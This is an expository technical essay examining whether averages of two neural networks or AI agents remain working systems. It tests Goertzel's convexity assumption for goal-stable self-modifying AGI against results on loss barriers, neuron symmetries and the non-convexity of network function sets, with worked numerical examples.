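# Whether a mixture of two AI systems is itself a working system, and whether the space of models is convex

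## What is being mixed, and what makes a mixture valid

A set is convex if every weighted average of two of its members is also a member. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because the midpoint between two opposite points lies in the hole. Some arguments about self-modifying AI (AI that can rewrite its own code, parameters or goals) depend on the assumption that the possible versions of a system form a convex set, so that a blend of two working versions also works.

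Goertzel (2024) states a convexity assumption explicitly in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind, and proposes "metagoals", which are goals about how a system may change its own goals. One metagoal allows the top-level goals to move by at most a fixed distance k over a short stretch of time. Under the same metagoal, the system must also steer its future into a region that is very likely to be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two of the system's "dynamic states" should also be a valid dynamic state. Goertzel uses this condition in a fixed-point argument to conclude that repeated self-modification settles near a pattern that further self-modification leaves unchanged.

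A dynamic state is a probability distribution over the states a system can be in during an interval of M minutes, where a state includes the system's goals, memory and cognitive processes. Suppose a toy system is always either searching or writing. Version A spends 80% of the interval searching and 20% writing, and version B spends 40% searching and 60% writing. The equal-weight average of their dynamic states is 60% searching and 40% writing. A weighted average of probability distributions is always a probability distribution, because its values are never negative and still add up to one, so the set of all distributions over states is convex. The assumption's only substantive claim is that the mixture is "valid", meaning that some actual AI system has that 60/40 distribution.

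Goertzel uses "valid" in the condition and "viable" in his explanation of it, and defines neither. He also changes what is being averaged. The condition refers to dynamic states, but when he sketches the argument, he restates it as a claim about weighted averages of system configurations. Averaging two configurations means producing one new set of parameters, or one new program, from two old ones, which is much harder than averaging two columns of percentages.

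Goertzel expects convexity because a complex AI system has "many adjustable internals". If adjusting them can produce behaviour patterns close to the ones already observed, he thinks convexity is likely. That condition is too easily met to justify the conclusion. It supports the claim that each behaviour has near neighbours, but leaves open whether a setting halfway between two others produces behaviour halfway between theirs. He calls his treatment semi-formal and says that the compactness, continuity and convexity conditions "may be tricky to fulfill".

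### Parameters, architecture, loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its architecture is the fixed layout they fill, which includes the number of layers, the width of each layer, and the connections between them. For the simplest kind of network, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, write the layout as a recursion. The input is z₀ = x, and layer ℓ computes z_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ z_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ), where the matrix W_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ hold that layer's parameters. The function σ is a simple non-linear function, often relu(u), which equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The entries of all the matrices and vectors together form one long list θ, which is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter.

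A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on a set of examples, so lower is better. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps that reduce the loss, usually on examples in random order. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further for a narrower job. Two networks fine-tuned from the same base share a starting point, unlike two networks trained from scratch with different random starts.

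A convex combination of A and B is a weighted average λA + (1−λ)B with λ between 0 and 1. A set is convex if it contains every convex combination of its points. The space of all parameter lists for one architecture is convex, and so is the set of all distributions. The open question in both cases is whether the subset of members that work well is also convex.

### Three things a mixture can be

A *weight average* of two networks is a network in which each parameter is a convex combination of the corresponding parameters of the two. The two networks must share an architecture so that their parameters correspond. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis on combining trained networks, *Model Merging* (2026), lists merging across different architectures as a direction for future work.

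An *output average* runs both networks on the same input and averages their outputs. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) defines it alongside the weight average for image classifiers. Its "WeightMix" is the single network with parameters λB + (1−λ)A. Its "LogitMix" uses the same λ to average the two networks' logits, the raw scores that each network assigns to the possible labels. Other researchers average the probabilities that each network derives from its logits, which can give a different result. For example, suppose one network gives a label 90% and its only rival 10%, while the other network gives 50% to each. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 70% and 30%, while averaging the logits gives 75% and 25%.

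A *behaviour mixture* picks one of the two systems at random, with probabilities λ and 1−λ, and uses it throughout. The idea is standard in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), a mixture of policies draws one policy at the first time step and uses it at every later step. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) writes such a mixture as a weighted sum of policies, but the sum denotes a random choice between the policies, not their addition.

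According to *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022), the probabilities with which such a lottery, or mixture policy, visits each state and takes each action are exactly the convex combination of the probabilities of its parts. If a fair coin decides between the two versions of the toy system above, the chance of finding the resulting system searching is 60%. Goertzel's convexity condition describes a behaviour mixture if it is read literally, as a statement about distributions, but something closer to a weight average if it is read as a statement about configurations.

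### One neuron, mixed three ways

The smallest useful example is a network with one input, one hidden neuron and two parameters: f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁·x). Let network A have (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and network B have (−1, −1). At x = 2, A outputs 1·relu(2) = 2 and B outputs −1·relu(−2) = 0. At x = −2, A outputs 0 and B outputs −2. So A returns positive inputs unchanged and outputs 0 for negative ones, and B does the reverse. With λ = ½, the mixtures are as follows.

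| System | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −2 |
| Weight average | 0 | 0 |
| Output average | 1 | −1 |
| Behaviour mixture | 2 or 0 | 0 or −2 |

The weight average has both parameters equal to 0, so it outputs 0 for every x. The output average computes x/2 for every x. At x = 2, the behaviour mixture also averages 1 over many restarts, but it never outputs 1.

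A behaviour mixture tosses the coin once and uses the chosen system throughout. For the inputs 2 and −2, it therefore outputs either 2 and 0, if the coin picks A, or 0 and −2, if it picks B. A system that tossed a new coin for every input could output 2 and then −2, a pair that neither A nor B ever produces.

The example also somewhat weakens the appeal to adjustable internals. This network has two adjustable weights, and no setting of them yields x/2, because w₂·relu(w₁·x) is zero on at least one side of the origin. A network with two hidden neurons can compute x/2 as ½·relu(x) − ½·relu(−x), so extra parts do help, which supports Goertzel. But the halfway behaviour required a larger network than either of the two it lies between.

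### Three senses of valid

The weakest requirement is that the mixture *runs*, meaning it accepts inputs and produces outputs. Every weight average within one architecture meets this requirement, because the architecture runs with any weights, including those that make it output 0 for every input.

A stronger requirement is that the mixture perform about as well as the two systems it came from, which can only be judged on a particular task. Suppose the task is to return the input unchanged, and the loss is the squared error averaged over x = 2 and x = −2. A and B are each exactly right on one input and off by 2 on the other, so each has loss (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The weight average is off by 2 on both inputs and has loss 4. The output average is off by 1 on both and has loss 1, lower than that of A or B. The behaviour mixture has loss 2 whichever network the coin picks. This ranking depends on the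 task. If the task were to output 0 for every input, the weight average would have zero loss.

Full-sized networks can fail in the same way. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image classifiers from identical starting parameters, varying only the random order of the training images and the random alterations made to them. For all but the smallest network they tried, the networks on the line between the two trained copies still ran, but their error rose as high as that of random guessing.

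The remaining sense is that the mixture *keeps a named property* of its parents, such as their goals or their training to refuse dangerous requests. Good performance does not guarantee this. In the one-neuron example, A and B each output 0 on one whole side of the origin. The output average has the lowest loss of all but lacks this property, since it outputs 0 only at x = 0. The behaviour mixture keeps every shared property checkable within a single run, because each of its runs is a run of A or B. It can still lose a property that shows only across runs. For example, A answers x = 2 the same way after every restart, but the mixture does not.

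Goertzel's metagoal is meant to limit how fast a system's goals change. A mixture that ran and scored well but had acquired quite different goals would defeat that purpose. His argument therefore seems to need mixtures to be valid in this last sense, at least for goals.

### The loss barrier

For weight averages, researchers have a standard measure of performance. They move in a straight line from one network to the other, record the loss along the way, and compare it with what the two endpoints would lead one to expect. Ito and colleagues, following a 2022 paper by Entezari and colleagues, define the loss barrier as

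barrier(A, B) = max over λ in [0, 1] of ( L(λA + (1−λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1−λ)L(B)] ),

where L is the loss. The term in square brackets is the weighted average of the two networks' own losses. Here is a calculation with made-up numbers, in which A has loss 0.20 and B has loss 0.40.

| λ (share of A) | Loss of the weight average | Weighted average of the two losses | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
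| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The greatest rise among the five points is 0.60, so we estimate the barrier at 0.60. A finer grid might show a higher peak, and Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced points. Kiss and colleagues note that the peak is usually near the midpoint. In the one-neuron example, the loss also peaks at the midpoint, where it is 4. The loss at each endpoint is 2, so the barrier is 2.

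Two networks are linearly connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. The threshold is a matter of convention. Frankle and colleagues, who measured error rate instead of loss, treated any barrier under 2% as zero to allow for noise.

Some definitions subtract the plain mean of the two losses, ½L(A) + ½L(B), at every point of the line. Frankle and colleagues did this for error rates, and Kiss and colleagues and Crisostomi do it for losses, with the proviso that the two networks have about the same loss. Without that proviso, the formula can give a positive barrier even when the loss has no bump. Suppose the loss falls evenly from 0.40 at B to 0.20 at A. The weighted formula gives a barrier of 0. The plain mean is 0.30 and the highest loss on the line is 0.40, at B, so the plain-mean formula gives a barrier of 0.10.

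A low barrier is also a fact about only one pair of networks, whereas a convex set must contain every mixture of its members. Three networks could be linearly connected pair by pair while the average of all three performed badly. Similarly, the outline of a triangle contains the straight line between any two corners but not the average of all three corners, which lies inside the triangle.

### Code, prompts and tools

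The systems discussed so far have been bare networks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the parameters of a language model and Σ is the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) likewise includes code and configurations as parts of a coding agent, alongside model parameters.

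Much of the self-modification that researchers have built so far happens in Σ. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) lists several such systems, including STOP, which improves a scaffold around a fixed model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents around a frozen one. When θ is fixed, two versions of an agent differ only in their scaffolds, and averaging their weights gives θ again. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an exception, in which a model edits its own parameters, so the weights of two versions can differ and be averaged.

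A scaffold has no obvious average. Computers store each character of a program as a number, so one could try averaging those numbers. In ASCII, < is 60, = is 61 and > is 62, so the average of "if x < 3:" and "if x > 3:" is "if x = 3:", which Python rejects as a syntax error. The corresponding line in C does compile, but it sets x to 3 and takes the branch every time, which neither original does. Numerical settings inside a program can be averaged easily. For example, time limits of 10 and 30 seconds average to 20 seconds.

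Prompts have the same difficulty. No sentence lies seven tenths of the way from "Reply in German" to "Reply in French". Someone could write "Reply in French 70% of the time", but that is a new instruction that describes a random choice between the two languages. Tools can't be averaged either. Suppose one version has a search engine and a calculator, and the other has a search engine and a terminal. With 1 for a tool that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the lists are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their average is (1, ½, ½), but a system can't have half a calculator or half a terminal. Pooling the tools, or keeping only the shared one, gives a usable list, but that list is the same for λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9.

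Outputs can be averaged if both agents produce something numerical, such as next-word probabilities over a common vocabulary. Two finished shell commands cannot be averaged, just as two lines of code cannot. A behaviour mixture can use both scaffolds unchanged, because it tosses the coin to choose one, then loads and runs it.

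## Proofs that networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set

Averaging the weights of networks with the same architecture always produces a network that runs, so only the stronger senses of "valid" are in doubt. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2020) distinguishes a network's parameter list from the function the network computes with it, called its realization. This gives two sets to check for convexity: the parameter lists that do well on a task, and the functions the architecture can compute.

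### Reordered neurons

In a hidden layer of K neurons that feeds a single output, neuron i adds c_i·σ(a_i·x + b_i) to the output, where a_i is its vector of incoming weights, b_i is its bias and c_i is its outgoing weight. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping two neurons along with their weights and biases leaves the function unchanged. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives the rule for networks of any depth, leaving out biases. If each matrix P_i reorders the neurons of layer i, while the inputs and outputs keep their order, then the weight matrices P_iᵀW_iP_(i−1) compute the same function as the original matrices W_i. The rule also covers convolutional networks, where P_i reorders whole channels instead of single neurons.

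Let G be the set of all parameter lists whose loss is at most some number c. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the function nor the loss, so G contains every reordering of each of its members. A layer of K neurons has K! orderings, which is 120 for five neurons. Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8*, slides for a university course, average the parameters over all of them. Each neuron occupies each position equally often, so every position in the average holds the same neuron, with mean incoming weights ā, mean bias b̄ and mean outgoing weight c̄. The output is K·c̄·σ(ā·x + b̄), which a single neuron with outgoing weight K·c̄ could compute.

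Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general rule that a convex set with a symmetry contains the average of all the symmetric copies of any member. If G is convex, it therefore contains the collapsed network. Averaging all hidden layers at once in the same way collapses each one to a single neuron. So G can be convex only if a network one neuron wide achieves a loss of c or less. Few interesting tasks meet that condition, because the first neuron of such a network reduces the whole input to one weighted sum, and everything afterwards depends on that number. An image classifier of this kind would have to tell cats from lorries by a single weighted sum of pixel values.

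Grosse and Ba apply the argument to the loss function. They conclude that the loss is not convex, because otherwise the collapsed network would have to be at least as good as the original, which they call "ridiculous". The version for sets is slightly stronger, because a function can be non-convex even if the points where it is at most c form a convex set for every c. For example, √|x| is not convex, but the points where it is at most c form the interval from −c² to c².

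The function |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) needs only two hidden neurons. One network that computes it has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Swapping the two neurons gives a copy with incoming weights (−1, 1) and the same outgoing weights. The equal-weight average of the two networks has incoming weights (0, 0), so it outputs 0 for every x. More generally, an average with a share λ of the original and 1−λ of the copy outputs |2λ−1|·|x|, which is half the correct value at λ = 0.75. With squared error averaged over x = 2 and x = −2, the loss is 0 for the original and the copy, 1 at λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75, and 4 at λ = 0.5. The loss barrier between the two networks is therefore 4, although they compute the same function.

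Even with a bias, a one-neuron ReLU network cannot compute |x|, because |x| falls and then rises as x grows, and the network's output cannot do both. So the parameter lists that compute |x| do not form a convex set at any width of two or more neurons. Trained networks behave similarly. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and Denton, 2024) reports that the straight line between two reordered copies of a trained network tends to meet a high loss barrier.

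### Rescaled neurons

The reordering argument does not cover tasks that one neuron can do, but for ReLU networks a different symmetry, rescaling, does. Suppose the network w₂·relu(w₁·x) must compute relu(x). The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) are exactly right, and so are (9, 1/9), because the larger incoming weight and the smaller outgoing weight cancel. Their average is (5, 5/9), which outputs 25/9 times the right answer. The correct settings are those with w₁·w₂ = 1 and w₁ positive. They form one branch of a hyperbola, and the line segment between any two points on it meets the curve only at its endpoints.

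Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove that averaging the weights of two perfect networks can produce an arbitrarily large error. They assume that some setting of the weights has zero loss, that the target outputs are not all zero, and that the activation function before the last layer is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by m multiplies its output by mᵏ for some fixed k. They start from a perfect network, multiply the second-to-last layer's weights by m and divide the last layer's by mᵏ, which leaves the function unchanged. For k = 1, which is the case for ReLU and positive m, the output of the network midway between the two is the correct output multiplied by (2 + m + 1/m)/4. That factor is 25/9 for m = 9 and about 25 for m = 99.

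Under one further assumption, the barrier remains unbounded even after the most favourable reordering of the neurons between those two layers. Zhao and colleagues also prove a related result for pairs of weight matrices that multiply each other directly, such as the query and key matrices in attention, the mechanism language models use to relate the words of a text to one another. If W₁W₂ = M, then the pair (W₁g⁻¹, gW₂) also has product M for any invertible matrix g. If M is invertible, the average of two such pairs can be arbitrarily far from every pair whose product is M.

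These barriers grow without limit only because the weights do. Zhao and colleagues show that if the weights of the rescaled copies of one network are bounded, the loss on the line between any two copies is bounded too. They suggest that averaging often works in practice because ordinary training reaches only a small part of the set of weights with zero loss.

### From parameters to functions

A reordered or rescaled network computes the same function as the original, so one could set both symmetries aside by treating the two networks as a single system and asking whether the set of functions is convex. This set is convex only if, for any two networks of the same architecture, some network of that architecture computes the average of their outputs.

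The functions that a one-neuron network without biases can compute do not form a convex set, since they include relu(x) and −relu(−x) but not their average, x/2. With biases, the network can compute this average on a bounded range of inputs. For instance, ½·relu(x + 2) − 1 equals x/2 between −2 and 2. But even with biases it cannot compute |x|/2, the average of relu(x) and relu(−x), because that function both falls and rises, and the output of a single neuron cannot do both.

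Petersen and colleagues prove that such failures are universal among ordinary networks. Their Theorem 2.1 covers every architecture with biases and at least one hidden layer, on any set of inputs that has an interior (so not, for example, a finite list of test points). The activation function σ must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness stays bounded on every bounded interval. Under these conditions, the set of functions that the architecture can compute is convex only if σ is a polynomial. The ten common activation functions they list, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, are all locally Lipschitz and none is a polynomial, so the set is not convex for any of them, however wide or deep the network.

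The proof has four steps.

1. Multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by a number multiplies the whole function by that number. So the set contains the straight line from each of its functions to the zero function. This makes it a star-shaped set, which is a set with at least one centre: a member from which the straight line to every other member stays inside the set.
2. Call functions linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and let D be the number of parameters. The set has at most D linearly independent centres. If it had D + 1, then step 1 would put all their weighted sums in the set as well, and the values of those sums at D + 1 suitable inputs would fill a space of D + 1 dimensions. But D parameters cannot fill D + 1 dimensions, for the same reason that a smooth curve cannot fill a square. The Lipschitz condition is there to exclude infinitely crinkled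 curves, which can.
3. In a convex set every member is a centre. So if the set of functions were convex, it would contain at most D linearly independent functions.
4. Changing the first layer's biases shifts a function sideways, and changing its weights stretches or squeezes it. Petersen and colleagues show that shifting and stretching produce infinitely many linearly independent functions unless σ is a polynomial. A non-polynomial σ therefore contradicts step 3.

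A single ReLU neuron with biases computes c·relu(wx + b) + d, which has four parameters (c, w, b and d), so D = 4. The functions relu(x), relu(x−1), relu(x−2), relu(x−3) and relu(x−4) bend at five different places, so none is a weighted sum of the others. If the set of functions the neuron can compute were convex, it could contain at most four functions that are independent in this way, so the set is not convex. The average of relu(x) and relu(x−1) also shows this directly, because it bends at two places and a single neuron's function bends at most once.

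The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes these sets as "star-shaped with few centers" and says that every constant function is a centre. So a network with the same architecture can always compute the average of a given network's output and a constant function. This guarantee is weak because a constant function ignores its input.

With a polynomial activation, the set may or may not be convex. For one input, one output, one hidden layer of N neurons and σ(x) = xᵐ, Petersen and colleagues state that it is convex exactly when N is at least m. When m = 2, one neuron can compute either (x + 1)² or −x², but it cannot compute their average, x + ½, because a single squared term plus a constant never gives a sloping line. Two neurons can compute it as ½(x + 1)² − ½x².

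### Allowing a small error

Petersen and colleagues raise the objection that exact equality is too strict a test, since nobody trains a network to perfection. The lack of convexity would hardly matter if every mixture lay close to some function that the architecture can compute. They call a set ε-convex if every weighted average of any number of its members lies within ε of some member, where the distance between two functions is the greatest difference between their outputs.

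Theorem 2.2 also rules this out, under slightly different conditions. The network has one output and at least one hidden layer, and its inputs come from a closed and bounded set. The activation function is continuous, is not a polynomial, and has a non-zero slope at some point. The set of computable functions is not dense in the continuous functions, meaning that there is a continuous function that networks of this size cannot approximate arbitrarily closely. Under these conditions no ε works, however large, even if the set also includes all the limits of its functions.

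To prove this, Petersen and colleagues first suppose that every mixture lies within ε of the set, however small ε is. Then the set together with its limits is convex, and because it also allows rescaling, it contains every weighted sum of its members. It also contains every function that a single neuron can compute, because the later layers can pass a number on almost unchanged. Weighted sums of enough neurons approximate every continuous function, so the set would be dense, which contradicts the assumption that it is not. Hence some mixture g lies at least some distance ε₀ from everything in the set. Multiplying g by 1,000 gives another mixture at a distance of at least 1,000·ε₀, and larger multiples lie proportionally farther away, so no ε is large enough.

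The neuron without biases shows the same scaling. On inputs from −2 to 2, every function it can compute differs from x/2 by at least 1 at either −2 or 2. Multiplying both parents by 100 makes their average 50x, and the error is then at least 100.

But the error relative to the output has not changed, because both times the network misses by the full size of the correct answer at the end where it fails. The theorem depends on functions of unlimited size. If all outputs stay between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 1 is enough, because the zero function is within 1 of every such function. Theorem 2.2 therefore rules out a universal absolute tolerance, but it does not estimate how far the worst mixture is from the nearest network for a system whose outputs have a known range.

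The density exception does occur. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) describes special activation functions with which networks of one fixed size can approximate every continuous function as closely as desired. A network of that size can therefore come as close as desired to any mixture. Petersen and colleagues prove that ReLU, parametric ReLU, the exponential linear unit, softsign, sigmoid and tanh do not have this property. They could not prove the same in general for the other four functions on their list, which include softplus and arctan, though they expect it to hold. With one hidden layer and at least two inputs, no activation function makes the set of networks dense.

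Petersen and colleagues also point out that Schauder's fixed-point theorem does not apply to the set of network functions, because the set is not convex. A fixed point is a state that a map sends to itself, which for training would be a network that a further training step leaves unchanged. Schauder's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map from a convex and compact set into itself. Compact means, roughly, that the set does not stretch out endlessly and contains all its limits. A fixed point may still exist for network functions, but showing this requires another proof.

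The set of networks of a fixed size is also not compact if the weights are unbounded. The function relu(nx) − relu(nx − 1) climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/n. As n grows, it approaches a step function, which no network with a continuous activation can compute. Petersen and colleagues use such steps to show that the set does not contain all of its limits when distance is measured by average error. Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020), in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces*, prove similar results for distances that also count differences in slope.

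Petersen and colleagues conjectured that the set of ReLU networks of a fixed size contains all its limits when distance is measured by the greatest error. They proved this only for one hidden layer. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) disproves the conjecture for two hidden layers. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) constructs a counterexample from networks with two inputs and hidden layers of three and two neurons.

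Capping the weights solves this problem, because the functions computable with weights below a fixed bound form a compact set, as Petersen and colleagues prove. The set is still not convex, because one neuron can compute relu(x) with a weight of 1 and relu(−x) with a weight of −1, but cannot compute their average.

### Rank, rounding and shape

For some restrictions on the parameters, a simple example is enough to show that the allowed set is not convex. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a language model by adding a low-rank update to a weight matrix. A matrix has rank 1 if it has a nonzero row and all its rows are multiples of that row. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has rank 1, and so does the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their average has rows (½, 0) and (0, ½), which are not multiples of each other, so its rank is 2.

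In practice, software stores such an update as a column times a row. Averaging the two columns gives (½, ½), as does averaging the two rows. The product of these averages is a matrix with ¼ in every entry. It has rank 1, but it is not the average of the two updates, which has rank 2.

Quantised networks restrict each weight to a few allowed values to save memory. If the allowed values are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, a weight cannot be 2.5, the average of 2 and 3. Rounding gives 2 or 3, so the mixture has the same value for that weight as one of the original networks. Every computer has this problem because it can store only finitely many numbers, but with ordinary 32-bit numbers the rounding error is about one part in ten million, which is small enough to ignore. With sixteen allowed values, the error can be half the difference between the two networks' weights.

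Networks of different shapes have no direct weight average, but if they differ only in the width of their hidden layers, padding can make their shapes match. Petersen and colleagues show that adding neurons whose weights are all zero widens a network without changing its function. But the average then depends on where the zero neurons are placed. Suppose we average the weights of relu(x), padded to two neurons, with those of |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). If the zero neuron is paired with the relu(−x) neuron, the equal-weight average is relu(x) + ¼·relu(−x). If it is paired with the relu(x) neuron, the average is ¼·relu(x). Neither equals the average of the two networks' outputs, which is relu(x) + ½·relu(−x).

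### Pairs and small regions

A single mixture outside a set is enough to make the set non-convex, so these proofs don't show how many pairs of networks have such a mixture. In the one-neuron network, for example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, 3) compute relu(x) and 3·relu(x), and their average (1, 2) computes 2·relu(x), which is exactly halfway between them. Theorem 2.1 also doesn't consider performance on a task. If the architecture cannot compute a mixture exactly, it may still be able to compute a nearby function that performs just as well.

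The reordering argument applies only to sets that contain every reordering of their members. A suitably reordered network may still mix well with another. Sharma and colleagues stress that the existing evidence for this concerns pairs. They find that the evidence does not support the stronger claim that the loss landscape is convex once one accounts for reordering, which would allow people to average three or more separately trained networks without added loss.

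The loss of an average also depends on how far apart the two networks are. Zhao and colleagues consider two equally good networks joined by a smooth curve of constant loss. If the curve has curvature at most κ and the networks are a small distance d apart, every point on the straight line between them lies within about κd²/8 of a network with that same loss. Halving d therefore cuts this bound to about a quarter. The rise in loss is at most the distance to that network times the greatest steepness of the loss. On the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 1, the curvature is at most about 0.71. The settings (1, 1) and (1.1, 1/1.1) are about 0.135 apart, so their average lies within about 0.0016 of a perfect setting, and it outputs 1.002 times the right answer. The settings (1, 1) and (9, 1/9) are about 8 apart, which is too far for the exact formula behind this estimate to give any bound.

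## Proofs of convexity, or something close to it, for wide or nearly linear networks

The theorems against convexity depend on keeping the number of neurons fixed. If a mixture may have more neurons than its parents, another network with one hidden layer can always compute the average of the outputs of two such networks. Suppose that A outputs the sum of c_i·σ(a_i·x + b_i) over its n neurons, and that B does the same with its own n neurons. We can put all 2n neurons in one layer, keep their incoming weights and biases, and multiply the outgoing weights of A's neurons by λ and those of B's neurons by 1−λ. For every input, the wider network outputs exactly λ times A's output plus 1−λ times B's. With n = 1 and λ = ½, averaging relu(x) and −relu(−x) this way gives the two-neuron network for x/2, ½·relu(x) − ½·relu(−x).

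Deeper networks of equal depth combine in the same way. Every connection between one of A's neurons and one of B's gets weight zero, so the two networks run in parallel until the last layer combines them. A matrix between two hidden layers grows from n² entries to 4n², half of them zero.

The set of functions that networks with one hidden layer can compute is convex if that layer can have any finite width. But each round of mixing doubles the width, so ten rounds turn a layer of 1,000 neurons into one of 1,024,000.

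Random sampling can undo the growth in width while introducing only a small error. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) uses it to shrink a single wide network, but the argument also works for a mixture. Suppose two ReLU networks without biases have m neurons each, with incoming weight vectors of length at most 1 and outgoing weights whose absolute values add up to at most S. Averaging their outputs gives a network with 2m neurons that still respects both limits. We then draw m of its neurons at random, with repeats allowed and with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their outgoing weights. Each drawn neuron gets an outgoing weight of the original sign and of size s/m, where s is the sum of the absolute outgoing weights in the mixture. The expected output of the sampled network equals the mixture's output, and the mean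 squared error is at most S²/m times the mean squared length of the inputs. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the mean, so with S = 10, inputs of length at most 1 and m = 10,000, some network of the original width is within 0.1 of the mixture in root-mean-square terms.

This doesn't contradict Petersen and colleagues' theorem about fixed tolerances, because that theorem depends on outputs of unlimited size, which the limit S rules out. For wide networks with modest outgoing weights, the set of functions can be quite close to convex. But the sampled network is not the average of the parents' weights, and someone would have to construct it.

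### Infinitely many neurons

Growth stops being a problem if the network is already infinitely wide. Researchers who study this limit, called the mean-field limit, write a network with N neurons as an average,

f(x) = (1/N)·Σ a_i·σ(w_i·x),

where w_i holds the incoming weights of neuron i and a_i is its outgoing weight. Since the order of the neurons doesn't matter, one can describe the network by a probability distribution ρ that puts mass 1/N on each point (a_i, w_i). An infinitely wide network can have any distribution ρ, and its output is

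f_ρ(x) = ∫ a·σ(w·x) dρ(a, w).

The integral is linear in ρ. If ρ_A and ρ_B describe two networks, then λρ_A + (1−λ)ρ_B is also a probability distribution, and its network outputs λf_A(x) + (1−λ)f_B(x). The set of infinitely wide networks is therefore convex. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, are both convex in the output, so the mixture's loss is at most the weighted average of the two losses. If both networks have loss at most c, then so does their mixture, so the networks that perform at least that well also form a convex set, for any c.

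In the one-neuron example, ρ_A puts all its mass on a neuron with both weights equal to 1, and ρ_B on one with both weights equal to −1. Their equal mixture has half its mass on each neuron and computes x/2. Averaging the weights instead puts all the mass at the midpoint, where both weights are 0, so the output is 0. Mixing distributions changes the proportion of each kind of neuron without changing any neuron's weights, as averaging does.

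Trained networks of finite width can come close to this picture. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues, 2023) summarises work by Chizat and Bach and by Mei and colleagues showing that if the layer is wide and the training steps are small, the neurons evolve almost independently and their distribution stays close to the solution of a differential equation. The usual assumptions are one hidden layer, independent random starting weights, bounded inputs and an activation function that is bounded and not too steep. Sigmoid and arctan qualify but ReLU does not, although Ferbach and colleagues mention that a weaker condition would do.

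Most networks in use violate the first assumption. With two or more hidden layers, a mixture of first-layer neurons passes through further non-linear layers, so the output is no longer linear in the distributions. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, treat deeper networks with mean-field methods, but they must keep the first and last layers fixed at their random starting values. Their error bound for one hidden layer also contains a factor e^(KT³), where K is a constant and T is the number of training steps times the step size. They point out that T = 1 was enough for an error below 16% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The inputs in that experiment were features computed by another network pre-trained on a larger image collection, which made the task easier.

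### Nearby networks

Averaging two networks' weights gives a network of the original size, so width alone doesn't justify doing it. The averaged network's output would exactly equal the average of the two networks' outputs if the output were linear in the parameters. If the output is only nearly linear, the difference depends on how far apart the two networks are.

For a fixed input, let g(t) = f(θ_B + t(θ_A − θ_B)) be the output along the straight line from B to A, and let d be the distance between θ_A and θ_B. If the second derivative of f in every unit direction has size at most M along this line, then |g″(t)| ≤ M·d².

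Let h(t) = g(t) − [t·g(1) + (1−t)·g(0)], which is the output of the weight average minus the output average. It is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. The bracket is a straight line in t, so h has the same second derivative as g. Compare h with the parabola p(t) = (M/2)·t(1−t)·d², which is also zero at both ends and has second derivative −M·d² everywhere. Neither p − h nor p + h ever curves upwards, and both vanish at the ends, so neither can be negative in between. At t = λ this gives

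|output of weight average − output average| ≤ (M/2)·λ(1−λ)·d².

The bound is largest at λ = ½, where it equals M·d²/8. Halving the distance quarters it.

The bound is tight for the network w₂·relu(w₁·x). When x = 1 and w₁ is positive, the network outputs w₁·w₂, so M = 1. Let A have weights (3, 3) and B have weights (1, 1), so that d² = 8. Their outputs are 9 and 1, which average 5. The weight average (2, 2) outputs 4, so the gap is 1, which equals the bound. Moving A halfway towards B, to (2, 2), makes the outputs 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The new weight average (1.5, 1.5) outputs 2.25, so the gap shrinks to ¼.

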